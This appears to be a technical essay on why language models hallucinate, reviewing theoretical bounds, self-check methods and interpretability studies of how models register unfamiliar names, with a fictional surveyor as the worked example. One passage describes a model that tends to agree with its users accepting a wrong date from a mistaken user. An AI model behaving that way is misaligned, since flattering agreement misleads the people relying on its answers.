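*h* ≥ *m* − *M* − 300·|*F*|/|*H*| − 7/√*n*

where

- *h* is the hallucination rate, the share of the model's output that is false;
- *m* is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by *n*;
- *M* is the model's miscalibration, from 0 for none up to 1;
- |*F*| is the number of true statements of the kind in question, and |*H*| is the number of false ones;
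- *n* is the number of training documents.

With a million documents, *m* = 0.2, *M* = 0.02 and a billion false statements for every true one, the hallucination rate is at least 0.173. The bound also assumes what Kalai and Vempala call regularity, which in its strict form means that all statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be true. This applies the second step of the argument about Pell's birthday to every unseen fact.

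Nobody can prove a much higher minimum hallucination rate in general, because Kalai and Vempala describe a program that roughly matches this one. It memorises every fact in the training data, gives those facts a total probability of 1 − *m*, and spreads the remaining *m* evenly over everything it has not seen. It is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates at a rate of at most *m*.

That program could check any of its own statements against its list and report whether the statement came from the training data, but it could not pick out the few unseen statements that happen to be true. The theorem therefore limits what a calibrated model can write, but leaves open how well the model can recognise statements it has made up. Kalai and Vempala regard their result as consistent with evidence that models can often detect their own hallucinations.

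The theorem also doesn't explain every invented detail. Few titles of books and articles appear only once in training text, because catalogues and their writers' web pages repeat them. Kalai and Vempala conclude that invented references are not statistically necessary, and suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) studies limited storage by analysing membership testing, the task of deciding whether an item belongs to a stored set. It doesn't assume that the model is calibrated.

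### From writing to judging

The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues extends this work to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". Its main idea is that a model that writes only valid responses must in effect be able to tell valid responses from errors. To make this precise, they define a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are valid responses drawn from the training text, and half are errors chosen uniformly at random. Any language model can take the test without being asked a question, because one can simply label a response valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. For a single question, the result is

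err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

where

- err is the share of the model's responses that are errors;
- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the model gets wrong, when it labels a response valid if its probability is above 1/|*E*|;
- |*V*| is the number of valid responses and |*E*| the number of plausible errors;
- *δ* is a measure of miscalibration. Let *A* be the set of responses to which the model gives a probability above 1/|*E*|. Then *δ* is the difference between the total probability of *A* under the model and its total probability in the training text.

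With many questions, |*V*| becomes the largest number of valid responses to any question, and |*E*| the smallest number of errors for any question.

The test counts two kinds of mistake, valid responses outside *A* and errors inside *A*. The two halves of the test have equal weight, so 2·err_iiv equals the probability that a training response falls outside *A* plus the fraction of all errors that lie inside *A*. The model gives each error inside *A* a probability above 1/|*E*|, so its total probability of writing one is at least that fraction. Outside *A*, each valid response has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so valid responses there have a total probability of at most |*V*|/|*E*|, and everything else the model writes there is an error. Adding the probabilities of errors inside and outside *A* gives the bound, where *δ* accounts for the difference between the model's and the training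 text's probability of a response outside *A*.

For Pell's birthday there are 364 errors and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose the training text always answers such questions with a date. A model with no information gives every date a probability of 1/365, which is below 1/364, so it labels every date an error. That label is correct for every date except the true one. But half of the Is-It-Valid items are valid, so rejecting everything scores 50%, not 99.7%. No response is in *A*, so *δ* is 0. The bound is then 1 − 2/364, or 0.9945, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 0.9973.

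Kalai and colleagues also have a version of the result about facts seen once. They assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from the possible ones and independently of every other question. Then, with probability at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

*N* is the number of training examples, and sr, the singleton rate, is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by *N*. Replies of "I don't know" don't count as answers. min|*E*| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, 364 for birthdays, and *δ* is as before. With a singleton rate of 0.2, 100 million examples and *δ* = 0.02, the error rate is at least 0.16. With only a million examples, the third term alone is about 0.12, so the bound is much weaker.

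The singleton rate matters because it estimates how often people will ask about birthdays that the training data doesn't contain at all. This doesn't mean the model gets the singletons themselves wrong, since a model that memorised its training data would answer those questions correctly. Real models also fail to learn many facts they have seen once, which adds errors the theorem does not cover.

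### Where the argument gives way

Many facts about a stranger are partly predictable. For example, a name is a clue to nationality. A self-check that accepts "Pell was English" and rejects "Pell was Bulgarian" will usually be right, but it relies on what the model learned about people with similar names, so it fails on the exceptions. Kalai and Vempala note a similar limit to their theorem. If many people eat the same lunch every day, a model can learn their habits and will hallucinate less often.

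Claims can also contradict one another. If the model writes that Pell was born in 1811 and became an apprentice in 1809, it can work out that at least one date is wrong without having stored either, but it cannot work out which one.

The third step, that the prompt holds no information, fails when the claim comes from someone better informed. If a user with the register open asks, "Wasn't Pell born on 9 October?", the question is evidence, and a model that tends to agree with its users will accept the right date. It would accept a wrong date from a mistaken user just as readily. Tests can also leak answers. Suppose a researcher pairs each person's real birthday with the model's own wrong guess. A checker can then answer every pair correctly, without any information about the people, by picking the date to which the model assigns the lower probability. The coin-toss result holds only if the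 researcher chooses the false date at random.

One might also train a separate detector on examples. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that a detector trained only on true statements typically can't detect hallucinations, but that detection becomes tractable if the training also includes false statements labelled as false. The labels help because they bring in outside information about what is false. They don't help much with arbitrary facts, since a label on one person's birthday is no evidence about anyone else's, and the detector would need a label for Pell.

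A model can escape these bounds by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator, and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. In the birthday example, a model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. It still scores 50% on Is-It-Valid, but *δ* rises to 1 because the model puts all its probability on a reply that the training text never gives, and the lower bound falls below zero. Hallucination is therefore inevitable only for calibrated models, and later training can make a model less calibrated. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, reduced hallucinations by deliberately concentrating a model's probability on facts it had learned well. Kalai and colleagues attribute the persistence of hallucinations after later training largely to tests that reward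 guessing. Abstaining avoids a false claim about Pell's birthday, but the model still can't tell the user whether 12 March is right.

The most general objection is that few real facts are wholly arbitrary. Even birthdays are not spread perfectly evenly over the year, though guessing a date twice as common as the average would still be right only about 1 time in 180. Pell's birth year is much more predictable. As a Victorian surveyor, he must have been born within a few decades of 1820, so a model that has stored nothing about him can reject 1611 and 1930 with confidence. But it cannot choose between 1811 and 1814, which are equally plausible.

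## How self-checks perform on famous and obscure subjects

If a self-check can use only what is in the model's weights and the prompt, it should work well on claims about famous subjects and get worse as the subjects become more obscure. Only one of the studies described here sorts its claims by how famous their subjects are. The others vary the kind of question, from quiz trivia to medical exams, so they provide less direct evidence about obscure subjects.

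### Quiz questions

Kadavath and colleagues took multiple-choice questions written by people, paired each correct answer with a randomly chosen wrong option, and asked models whether each answer was true. Their largest model, with 52 billion weights, was well calibrated apart from some overconfidence near 0 and 1. It was poorly calibrated on its own answers when the prompt had no worked examples, and P(True), the probability it gave that an answer was true, was usually close to 0.5. Adding worked examples improved calibration much more than AUROC, so the examples seem to have taught the model how to use the scale but done little to help it recognise its own errors.

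Models of every size were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them, probably because a weaker model's mistakes are cruder. A model checking its own answers doesn't have this advantage.

Seeing five of their own sampled attempts helped models judge short answers by giving them something to compare. When asked whether James Monroe was the third president of the United States, for example, the model would first see a list of its guesses: Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Jefferson again and George Washington. Jefferson appears twice, which is a clue the model wouldn't get from the question alone. The method helped less with long answers such as computer programs.

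Answers that the largest model scored above 0.5 were right far more often than its answers overall, and this gap grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues took this as a sign that checking improves faster than answering. But their overall figures weight five tasks equally, and only one is trivia. The others are arithmetic, mathematical word problems, programming and supplying the last word of a passage. A model can check a sum by redoing it, but it can't check a fact like Pell's birth year that way.

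### Biographies

Biographies come closer to Pell's case. In *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, Tu, Meng and colleagues (2024), at the software company Salesforce, used 183 biographies by ChatGPT whose claims Min and colleagues had already had people mark as supported or unsupported. They put each claim back to ChatGPT and calculated two shares:

- *K*, which they call Self-Known, is the share of supported claims that the model accepts.
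- *U*, which they call Self-Unknown, is the share of unsupported claims that the model rejects.

A perfect checker would score 100% on both. A checker that accepts everything would have a *K* of 100% and a *U* of 0.

ChatGPT was tested with three prompts. In the first, it saw the bare claim, such as "Lanny Flaherty is an American", and had to judge whether it was true or false. In the second, it saw the claim rewritten as a question and a proposed answer ("What nationality is Lanny Flaherty?", "American") and had to judge whether the answer was true. The third added the option "None of the above" to the second.

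ChatGPT gave similar results whether it was shown the bare claim or the question with its proposed answer. Adding "None of the above" as an option made it reject many supported claims that it had accepted before, especially claims from the later parts of a biography, but hardly any more unsupported ones. Tu and colleagues concluded that the extra option measures the model's knowledge more accurately, and used it in the rest of their tests. That may be right if the newly rejected claims were lucky guesses about things like nationality. But the option made the check less useful for finding errors, because most of the additional claims it rejected were true.

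With this wording, even the strongest models tested (GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus) accepted only around half of their own supported claims, so a user who deleted everything the model rejected would lose about half of what was true. These results also leave out the people about whom a model gave no useful answer. Asked for 500 biographies, Claude 3 Opus gave no useful answer to 42% of the requests and Gemini 1.5 Pro to 30%, against 0.4% for Mixtral, an open model. The refusals probably concerned mostly obscure people, so the figures for the models that refused often are likely to describe their better-known subjects.

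In another experiment, Tu and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro Wikipedia passages to write from, which made its biographies more accurate. When the model judged the claims in these biographies, it rejected more of both the supported and the unsupported ones than before. They suggest that the model had no prior knowledge of what the passages said and so mistook accurate statements for errors.

### A formula linking self-judgment to accuracy

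Tu and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates a text's factuality, the share of its claims that are true, from *K* and *U*:

factuality = (1 − *U*) / (2 − *U* − *K*)

It takes only some counting to see where this comes from. Call the factuality *F*. The model accepts a share *K* of the true claims and a share 1 − *U* of the false ones, so the share of all claims that it accepts is

*KF* + (1 − *U*)(1 − *F*).

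If the model accepts exactly as many claims as are true, this expression equals *F*. Collecting the terms in *F* gives *F*(2 − *U* − *K*) = 1 − *U*, and dividing by 2 − *U* − *K* gives the formula. The assumption means that the model wrongly rejects as many true claims as it wrongly accepts false ones.

For example, suppose a set of biographies makes 100 claims, of which 60 are true. A model that accepts 48 of the true claims and 12 of the false ones has *K* = 0.8 and *U* = 0.7. It accepts 60 claims, and the formula gives 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, which is the correct share of true claims. This result proves little, as other checkers given the same 100 claims show.

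| Checker | *K* | *U* | Formula gives | Real factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 48 true and 12 false claims | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Accepts 60% of claims at random | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Accepts everything | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Makes no mistakes | 1 | 1 | 0/0 | 0.6 |

The random checker has an AUROC of 0.5 and still satisfies the formula exactly. For any checker that accepts claims at random, the formula returns the share it accepts. Tu and colleagues found that the formula's estimates for ChatGPT closely matched the human marks in each fifth of the biographies. This shows that ChatGPT accepted roughly the right number of claims in each fifth, but not necessarily the right ones.

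They state the assumption that the model is not overconfident, and warn that a model with a *K* of 100% and a *U* of 0 could still write falsehoods. Their own derivation uses the probabilities of whole texts and also assumes that a model is about as likely to write the false parts as the true ones. The counting argument doesn't need this second assumption.

The formula also can't replace outside evidence, because calculating *K* or *U* requires knowing which claims are true. Oddly, it assigns lower factuality to text from models that are better at rejecting false claims, a pattern Tu and colleagues also saw across models. This need not mean that models good at detecting errors write less accurately, because under the assumption, a model that rejects more claims must have written fewer true ones.

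### Detection rates and page views

The study that sorts claims by popularity is *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* by Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025), researchers at the Japanese telecoms company NTT. They started from 26,803 sentences, each stating a fact that links two things, such as a musician and the country he comes from. The test had three steps:

1. A model paraphrases the sentence. "Paul Mounsey released NahooToo as his second album as a musician from Scotland" is one result.
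2. The same model makes a false version that sounds true by changing one key phrase, here "Scotland" to "Ireland".
3. The same model reads each version separately and answers yes or no to whether it contains misinformation.

In one condition the model answered the last question immediately. In another it first wrote down what it could recall about each part of the sentence. This resembles the planned questions of Chain-of-Verification, except that the model does everything in one reply. Half of the sentences are false, so a checker that always answers "no misinformation" would be 50% accurate.

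| Model | False sentences caught, answering at once | False sentences caught, after reasoning | Accuracy, answering at once | Accuracy, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21.9% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 73.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23.3% | 58.4% | 59.9% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.4% | 68.5% | 68.6% | 78.9% |

Reasoning before answering made a large difference, in line with the finding by Calderon and colleagues that thinking mostly helps a model recall facts it has stored. However, the published precision figures imply that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly flagged more true sentences after reasoning, about 11% compared with about 4% when it answered at once. These models are old by 2026 standards, and newer ones probably do better on the same sentences.

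To test the effect of popularity, Kadotani and colleagues added the Wikipedia page views of the two things each sentence links, then divided the sentences into 20 groups by this total. Groups with more page views tended to have higher detection rates. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders match and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.57. This is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.008). The researchers concluded that models can detect hallucinations if their weights hold enough knowledge.

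The correlation is in the expected direction, but it is weaker evidence about obscure people than it looks. The measure adds two sets of page views, so a sentence about a little-known musician from Scotland counts as popular because of Scotland's page views. Topic may also account for some of the correlation. GPT-3.5 Turbo caught more than 80% of the false sentences about geography and companies, but fewer than 40% of those about people and entertainment. A rank correlation also doesn't show how much detection falls between the most and least viewed groups.

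The false sentences also differ from real hallucinations because the model wrote them on instruction. Kadotani and colleagues tested this difference by blanking out the changed phrase and having the model fill the gap. It chose the same false phrase 3.17% of the time, compared with about 0.8% for a random choice. They take this as a sign that their sentences reproduce real hallucinations, but the model filled the gap differently about 97% of the time. Since models find their own spontaneous errors plausible, detection rates for real hallucinations could well be lower.

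A model's default verdict on an unfamiliar claim seems to vary with the setting. GPT-3.5 Turbo called nearly everything free of misinformation when it answered immediately. Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to reject accurate statements it had not learned when given the option "None of the above". The two tests used different models and different questions, so it isn't clear which difference matters more. In both tests, a user could easily mistake the model's default answer for an assessment of the claim.

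### Specialised fields

*Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, by Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), reports results that seem to contradict the link with popularity. They compared five models on three sets of questions chosen to require increasingly specialised knowledge. TruthfulQA asks general questions that invite common misconceptions, MMLU covers academic subjects, and MedMCQA comes from medical entrance exams. They tried nine ways of scoring an answer, from plain P(True) to methods that sample four answers and compare them.

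Accuracy fell as the questions became more specialised, but the self-checks did not get steadily worse. GPT-4.1 answered 65% of the general questions, 56% of the academic ones and 42% of the medical ones correctly, while the AUROC of its P(True) self-check was 0.71, 0.62 and 0.64. Ministral 3 3B, a much smaller model, answered 36%, 35% and 20% correctly, with AUROCs of 0.57, 0.67 and 0.65. Kapikiran and colleagues conclude that a model need not be very capable to assess its own answers reliably.

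One explanation is that specialised facts are not always obscure. Thousands of textbooks and websites may explain a point of pharmacology that few people outside medicine know, whereas hardly anyone has written about Pell. Another is that a checker can reach a high AUROC by detecting only which facts the model has stored, as in the earlier example of 1,000 claims. Kapikiran and colleagues did not report results for known and unknown facts separately, so we can't tell from their figures whether either explanation is right.

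The claim of stability also rests on a favourable choice of method. The comparison across all five models uses whichever of the nine methods scored best for each model and question set, which nobody could know in advance. The scores are not high either. An AUROC of 0.64 means that the method ranks a wrong answer above a right one more than a third of the time.

In tests by Kapikiran and colleagues, when a model picks the best of its own four answers and the probability of that pick serves as its confidence, the AUROC is only 0.51 to 0.56. This makes sense, because one of four invented dates will always look best. When they added "None of the above" to the list and counted a high probability for it against the answer, AUROC rose in 11 of 12 comparisons and accuracy barely changed. Kadavath and colleagues had instead replaced one of the options in multiple-choice tests with "none of the above",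 and accuracy and calibration both fell because their models were reluctant to choose it. The option seems more useful for scoring confidence than as an answer, because a model may almost never select it but still give it more probability when unsure, which can help rank answers by confidence.

### Compared with plain answer probability

A self-check takes an extra step, so it is only worth running if it is a better measure of confidence than the probability the model already gave to the words of its answer. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared the two using five small open models and multiple-choice questions. In the self-check, the model judged whether its chosen answer was correct, and the score was the probability it gave to "True". The paper compared this with two scores based on the probability of each option's text. One adds up the logarithms of the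 word probabilities, and the other averages them so that long options aren't penalized for their length.

ARC-Challenge contains difficult science questions that require reasoning, while TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. The table gives the AUROC of each score for three of the models.

| Test | Model | Average probability | Self-check | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen 7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 |
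| ARC-Challenge | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 |
| ARC-Challenge | TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen 7B | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| TruthfulQA | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |
| TruthfulQA | TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |

On the science questions, keeping the half of Qwen 7B's answers with the highest self-check scores cut its errors to 12%, compared with 36% for the half with the highest average probability. But total probability cut errors to 15% without a second pass. On TruthfulQA, total probability did better than the self-check, with errors of 26% against 35%. Comparisons with total probability aren't exact, because it sometimes selects a different answer, and Phalod grades it on the answers it selects.

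TinyLlama's 0.363 is worse than guessing, so it tended to give its wrong answers higher self-check scores than its right ones. Rephrasing the self-check as an audit also raised a smaller Qwen model's result on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620. Phalod suggests that a model may detect shaky reasoning but miss a fluent falsehood, though he cautions that the two tests differ in several ways. If that is right, self-checks can fail even on famous subjects, because a misconception may appear in training text so often that the model both states it and scores it as correct.

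*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) measured confidence only by the average log-probability of the words in an answer. Four open models with seven to nine billion weights answered 8,000 factual questions in their own words at each of seven levels of randomness, giving 224,000 answers. On quiz questions, at the third-highest level of randomness, the confidence score's AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.85. This counts against the assumption by Tu and colleagues that models write true and false statements with about equal probability, at least for short answers.

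Cacioli prefers a measure that expresses how much the confidence score reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right:

*I*(correct; confidence) / *H*(correct)

*H* is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before seeing the confidence score, and *I* is the amount that the score removes. Suppose a model is right half the time, so that *H* is 1 bit. Of 50 answers with high confidence, 40 are right, and of 50 with low confidence, 10 are right. Seeing the score leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, a reduction of 28%. The AUROC in this example is 0.80, so a score can have a high AUROC and still leave most of the uncertainty in place.

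On the quiz questions, the score removed between 15% of the uncertainty (Gemma 2) and 30% (the base version of Llama 3). On a second question set, it removed 9% to 16%. More accurate models did not reliably have more informative scores. Gemma 2 was the most accurate on the quiz but had the least informative score, so abstaining helped it least. Answering only the half of the questions with the highest confidence raised its accuracy from 62.7% to 80.1%, and raised base Llama 3's from 47.8% to 74.0%.

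The score was least informative on science and technology for all four models, and most informative on pop culture and entertainment for three of them. This would fit a link between how informative the score is and how often a subject appears in training text, if people write more about pop stars than about engineers, but Cacioli did not measure that frequency.

Errors in marking answers can distort all such numbers, as this paper's revisions show. Earlier versions reported that ranking the models by accuracy gave the exact reverse of ranking them by how informative their confidence was. The July 2026 revision withdrew this finding because the program that marked the answers had often failed to find a correct answer inside a longer sentence. It had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. People judged that 18.4% of the answers the corrected program still rejects are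 right. A self-check that correctly accepts one of these answers will appear to have failed.

### Agreement between repeated answers

Sampling methods such as SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy have the model answer the original question several times, which avoids the default verdicts of a true-or-false question. Suppose eight attempts at "When was Josiah Pell born?" give 1806, 1809, 1811, 1812, 1815, 1818, 1820 and 1824. No two agree, so the semantic entropy is ln 8, or about 2.08, the highest possible for eight answers. If a draft biography gives 1811, only one of the eight attempts supports it, so the claim's SelfCheckGPT score is 7/8, or 0.875, which marks it as suspect.

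The check worked without access to the right year, 1814, which is not among the eight answers. Scattered answers are a sign of ignorance only because nothing pushes a model without the fact toward one year. If its guesses were spread evenly over 20 plausible years, the chance of all eight agreeing would be 1 in 20⁷, about one in a billion. For a claim with two possible answers, such as whether Pell's first child was a boy, eight random guesses would all agree once in 128 times, and three would agree once in four.

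As with P(True), the meaning of the score depends on the number of possible answers. An even split between "boy" and "girl" has an entropy of only 0.69, although it shows complete ignorance. For a birth year, the same entropy could mean that the model split its answers between two documented dates.

A model can also repeat a wrong guess. Suppose that most of the Victorian surveyors in its training text worked for the Ordnance Survey, the national mapping agency, but Pell worked for a railway company. Asked who employed him, the model may say "the Ordnance Survey" all eight times. The entropy is then 0, the same as for a fact the model has stored, but the claim is false. This can happen without a misprint in the training text if a pattern there is strong enough to give one guess most of the probability. Misconceptions like those in TruthfulQA should cause the same failure. A program that always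 picks the most likely next word will also repeat any guess, however weakly supported, so agreement is informative only when the program lets the answers vary enough.

Self-checks can also fail in the opposite way, when correct answers differ in precision. Asked where Pell was born, the model might say "Whitby" three times, "Yorkshire" three times and "England" twice. All eight answers are correct, but semantic entropy groups two answers together only if each implies the other, and being born in Yorkshire doesn't imply being born in Whitby. The three groups give an entropy of 1.08, slightly more than the 1.03 for the earlier set of ten answers that contained two wrong birth years. SelfCheckGPT also penalises the more precise claim. Five of the eight answers fail to support "Whitby", for a score of 0.625, while all eight support "England", for a score of 0, so a biography may pass this check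 because it is vague.

Questions with many right answers cause the same trouble. Kadavath and colleagues credit the researcher Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers at random will be right about three times in four, even though nearly all its answers will differ. Disagreements between sources can have the same effect. A model that gives Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August half the time and 27 August the other half has learned both accounts that Pan and colleagues found.

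Recent comparisons have mostly left out agreement among a model's answers. Phalod did not test semantic entropy or self-consistency, and Cacioli scores only the probability of single answers. Kapikiran and colleagues come closest, testing whether a model still judges one of its answers better after seeing its other attempts. For Ministral 3 3B, seeing them raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.61 on general questions and from 0.68 to 0.69 on academic ones, and left it at 0.67 on medical ones. For GPT-4.1, it raised the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.58 on academic questions, but lowered it from 0.65 to 0.63 on general questions and from 0.59 to 0.56 on medical ones. Neither model showed the clear gain that Kadavath and colleagues found on short answers in 2022.

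## How a model can register that an entity is unfamiliar

The argument about Pell's birthday compared two histories that differ only in the date, and a model's verdict on 12 March was right in only one of them. The statement "this model has no record of Pell's birthday" is true in both, so the same verdict on it can be right both times. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a model noticing that it has no record of the date, even though the model can't check the date itself.

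A familiarity signal is anything in a model's states or outputs that shows whether the model has information about an entity, regardless of whether its answer is true. Labelled examples can help detect that a person is unfamiliar to a model, even though they can't help it work out a stranger's birthday. The model's internal states may look alike whenever it has stored nothing about a person, in which case a detector trained on thousands of other strangers would also work on Pell.

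### Estimates from the question alone

Kadavath and colleagues trained a predictor called P(IK), for "I know", that estimates the probability that a model will answer a question correctly. It uses the model's state at the last word of the question, before the model has produced any answer. For "On what day was Josiah Pell born?", the ideal estimate is 1/365 if the model can only guess. The predictor can come close to that without any information about Pell if it has learned that the model usually fails on such questions about people like him.

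To test whether the predictor had learned anything general, the researchers trained it only on quiz questions and then tried it on arithmetic, programming and predicting the last word of a passage. It could still distinguish problems the model could solve from those it couldn't, but it was poorly calibrated, so its probabilities no longer matched how often the model was right. P(IK), the predicted probability that the model knows the answer, also rose when the prompt included a text that answered the quiz question, even though the predictor had been trained on questions without such texts. Correct hints to mathematical problems raised it too.

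The predictor therefore responds to the information available to the model as well as to the wording of the question. It may still measure general difficulty, since a question is easier for anyone who has the answer in front of them. The difference between general difficulty and what a particular model knows matters for a person whom one model's training text covers well and another's omits, but it hardly matters for someone as obscure as Pell, because every model will fail on his birthday.

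Training such a predictor takes thousands of marked answers. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, tried to do without them. They ask the model whether it is capable of answering a question accurately, and read off the probability that it replies "Yes". Their method, Internal Confidence, adds a refinement. A language model processes text in a few dozen layers, each of which updates a state for every word, and only the last layer's state normally determines the output. Chen and colleagues compute the probability of "Yes" from the states at every layer and word, then take a weighted average. The weight at distance *d* from the last layer is proportional to

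exp(−*d*²)

and the same rule applies to the distance from the last word. The last layer gets about 72% of the weight and the one before it about 27%, so slightly more than half of the final score is the ordinary probability of "Yes".

The tests covered three models on quiz questions, science questions and mathematical word problems. A question counted as known if the model's most likely answer was correct. The refinement's average AUROC was 0.60 for Phi (3.8 billion weights), 0.64 for Llama (8 billion) and 0.67 for Qwen (14 billion), compared with 0.60, 0.56 and 0.61 for the ordinary probability of "Yes". All of these averages are low, and the refinement did not improve the score for Phi, the smallest model. The refinement's main advantage is speed. On the mathematical problems, it took 0.3 seconds per question with Qwen, compared with 22 seconds for P(True) and 152 for semantic entropy,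 and its AUROC was no worse.

### Features that respond to known and unknown names

A score of this kind doesn't show what inside the model produces it. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the source with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of a few items, called features, from a large dictionary. People can often say what a feature responds to, such as a positive tone or a particular topic.

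The researchers took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had Gemma 2, an open model from Google, complete sentences about them. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the rest. They scored each feature by the share of known names on which it was active minus the share of unknown names on which it was active. A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. To find a feature that works for every kind of entity, they calculated this score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. They found the feature for unknown names in the same way, with the subtraction reversed.

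In the two-billion-parameter version of the model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature for known names that was active on Michael Jordan, San Francisco, *12 Angry Men* and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another feature, for unknown names, was active on "Michael Joordan", a player called Wilson Brown, "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers, well before the model produces a word. On 283 titles of songs released after the training cutoff, the feature for unknown names was active more often and the one for known names less often.

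A feature can accompany a behaviour without causing it, so the researchers changed the features' strength and observed how the chat version of the model responded to 100 questions about unknown entities.

- Left alone, it declined some of them.
- With the unknown-name feature turned up, it declined nearly all of them, whatever the kind of entity.
- With that feature removed from the weights, it declined far fewer.
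- With the known-name feature turned up, it declined slightly fewer.

Without any changes, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, who doesn't exist. When the researchers turned up the known-name feature, it invented details about him. When they turned up the unknown-name feature instead, it declined to answer a question about a famous player.

These interventions were large, adding a quantity about twice the size of the model's whole state at that layer. The control was to turn up ten randomly chosen features by the same amount. The same changes had weaker effects in the larger, nine-billion-weight Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. The features came from the version of Gemma before chat training, when developers teach a model to decline to answer, so chat training seems to have used a signal that the model already had.

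The features also affect how the model looks up facts. To complete "LeBron James was born in the city of", a model first assembles information about James at the last word of his name. Attention, which carries information from earlier words to later ones, then moves the relevant part to the end of the sentence, where the model picks the next word. Some parts of Gemma's attention drew more on known names than on unknown ones. Turning up the unknown-name feature made them draw less on a name, even a famous one. An unfamiliar name thus makes the model more likely to decline to answer and less likely to use whatever it has stored about that name.

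This is encouraging for self-checks, but a model with features that separate known names from unknown ones can still claim to know a name it doesn't. Ferrando and colleagues also asked the model whether it was sure it knew an entity, with yes or no as the options. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities, and changing the features shifted its answers only slightly.

They also looked for features that predict errors among the questions a chat model tried to answer. The best one in Gemma 2B, an earlier model, had an AUROC of 0.73 and was active on text about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. This feature is closer to what a self-check needs because it concerns the answer to a question and not only a name, but it is much less reliable.

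### When the name is familiar and the fact is missing

Researchers at Anthropic described a related mechanism in 2025, after tracing which features promote or suppress others in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In that model, features that lead to "I don't know" are active by default, and features that respond to known entities suppress them. The researchers suggested that hallucinations often occur when this suppression happens by mistake. Their method doesn't trace what determines which words a model attends to, so it would not have detected the effect on attention that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma.

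Letting a familiar name suppress the "I don't know" reply makes sense if a model that recognises a name usually has the fact the user wants. It fails when the model recognises the name but lacks the fact. A model asked who made Isambard Kingdom Brunel's tall hat will recognise Brunel, which suppresses "I don't know", and the most likely answer is then the name of a plausible London hatter.

| | The model has the fact | The model lacks the fact |
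|---|---|---|
| It recognises the name | It answers correctly | It invents an answer |
| It doesn't recognise the name | It declines, though it could have answered | It declines |

Real models don't fit this table exactly, because recognition is a matter of degree and a model can recognise a name and still decline. But the table shows why the signal that stops a model from inventing Pell's birthday may not stop it from inventing a hatter for Brunel. The experiments on Gemma couldn't test this case, because the researchers would have counted Brunel as known once the model got two facts about him right.

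The signal also applies to a whole subject, so it can't separate the true claims about that subject from the false ones. If the model doesn't recognise Pell, the signal applies equally to all five claims in his biography, though three are true. A user who learns that the model has little information about Pell should look everything up, but still can't tell from the signal whether the birth year or the birthplace is wrong.

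### Sorting errors by their link to the subject

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tried to separate errors caused by a familiar name from plain ignorance. They turned Wikidata facts about people into 12,293 unfinished sentences, such as "The name of the father of [person] is". Each fact was a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They left out citizenship because a model can often guess it from a name. Two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, completed every sentence with their most likely words.

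Next, the researchers blocked attention from the person's name, so that no information about the person could reach the point where the model picks its answer. If the model had relied on the name, its probabilities for the next word should change a lot. If the answer was a generic guess, they should hardly change. The researchers measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With *P* as the probabilities before blocking, *Q* as those after it, and *M* as the average of the two, it is

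½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)

which is 0 when blocking changes nothing and 1 when the two sets of probabilities don't overlap at all.

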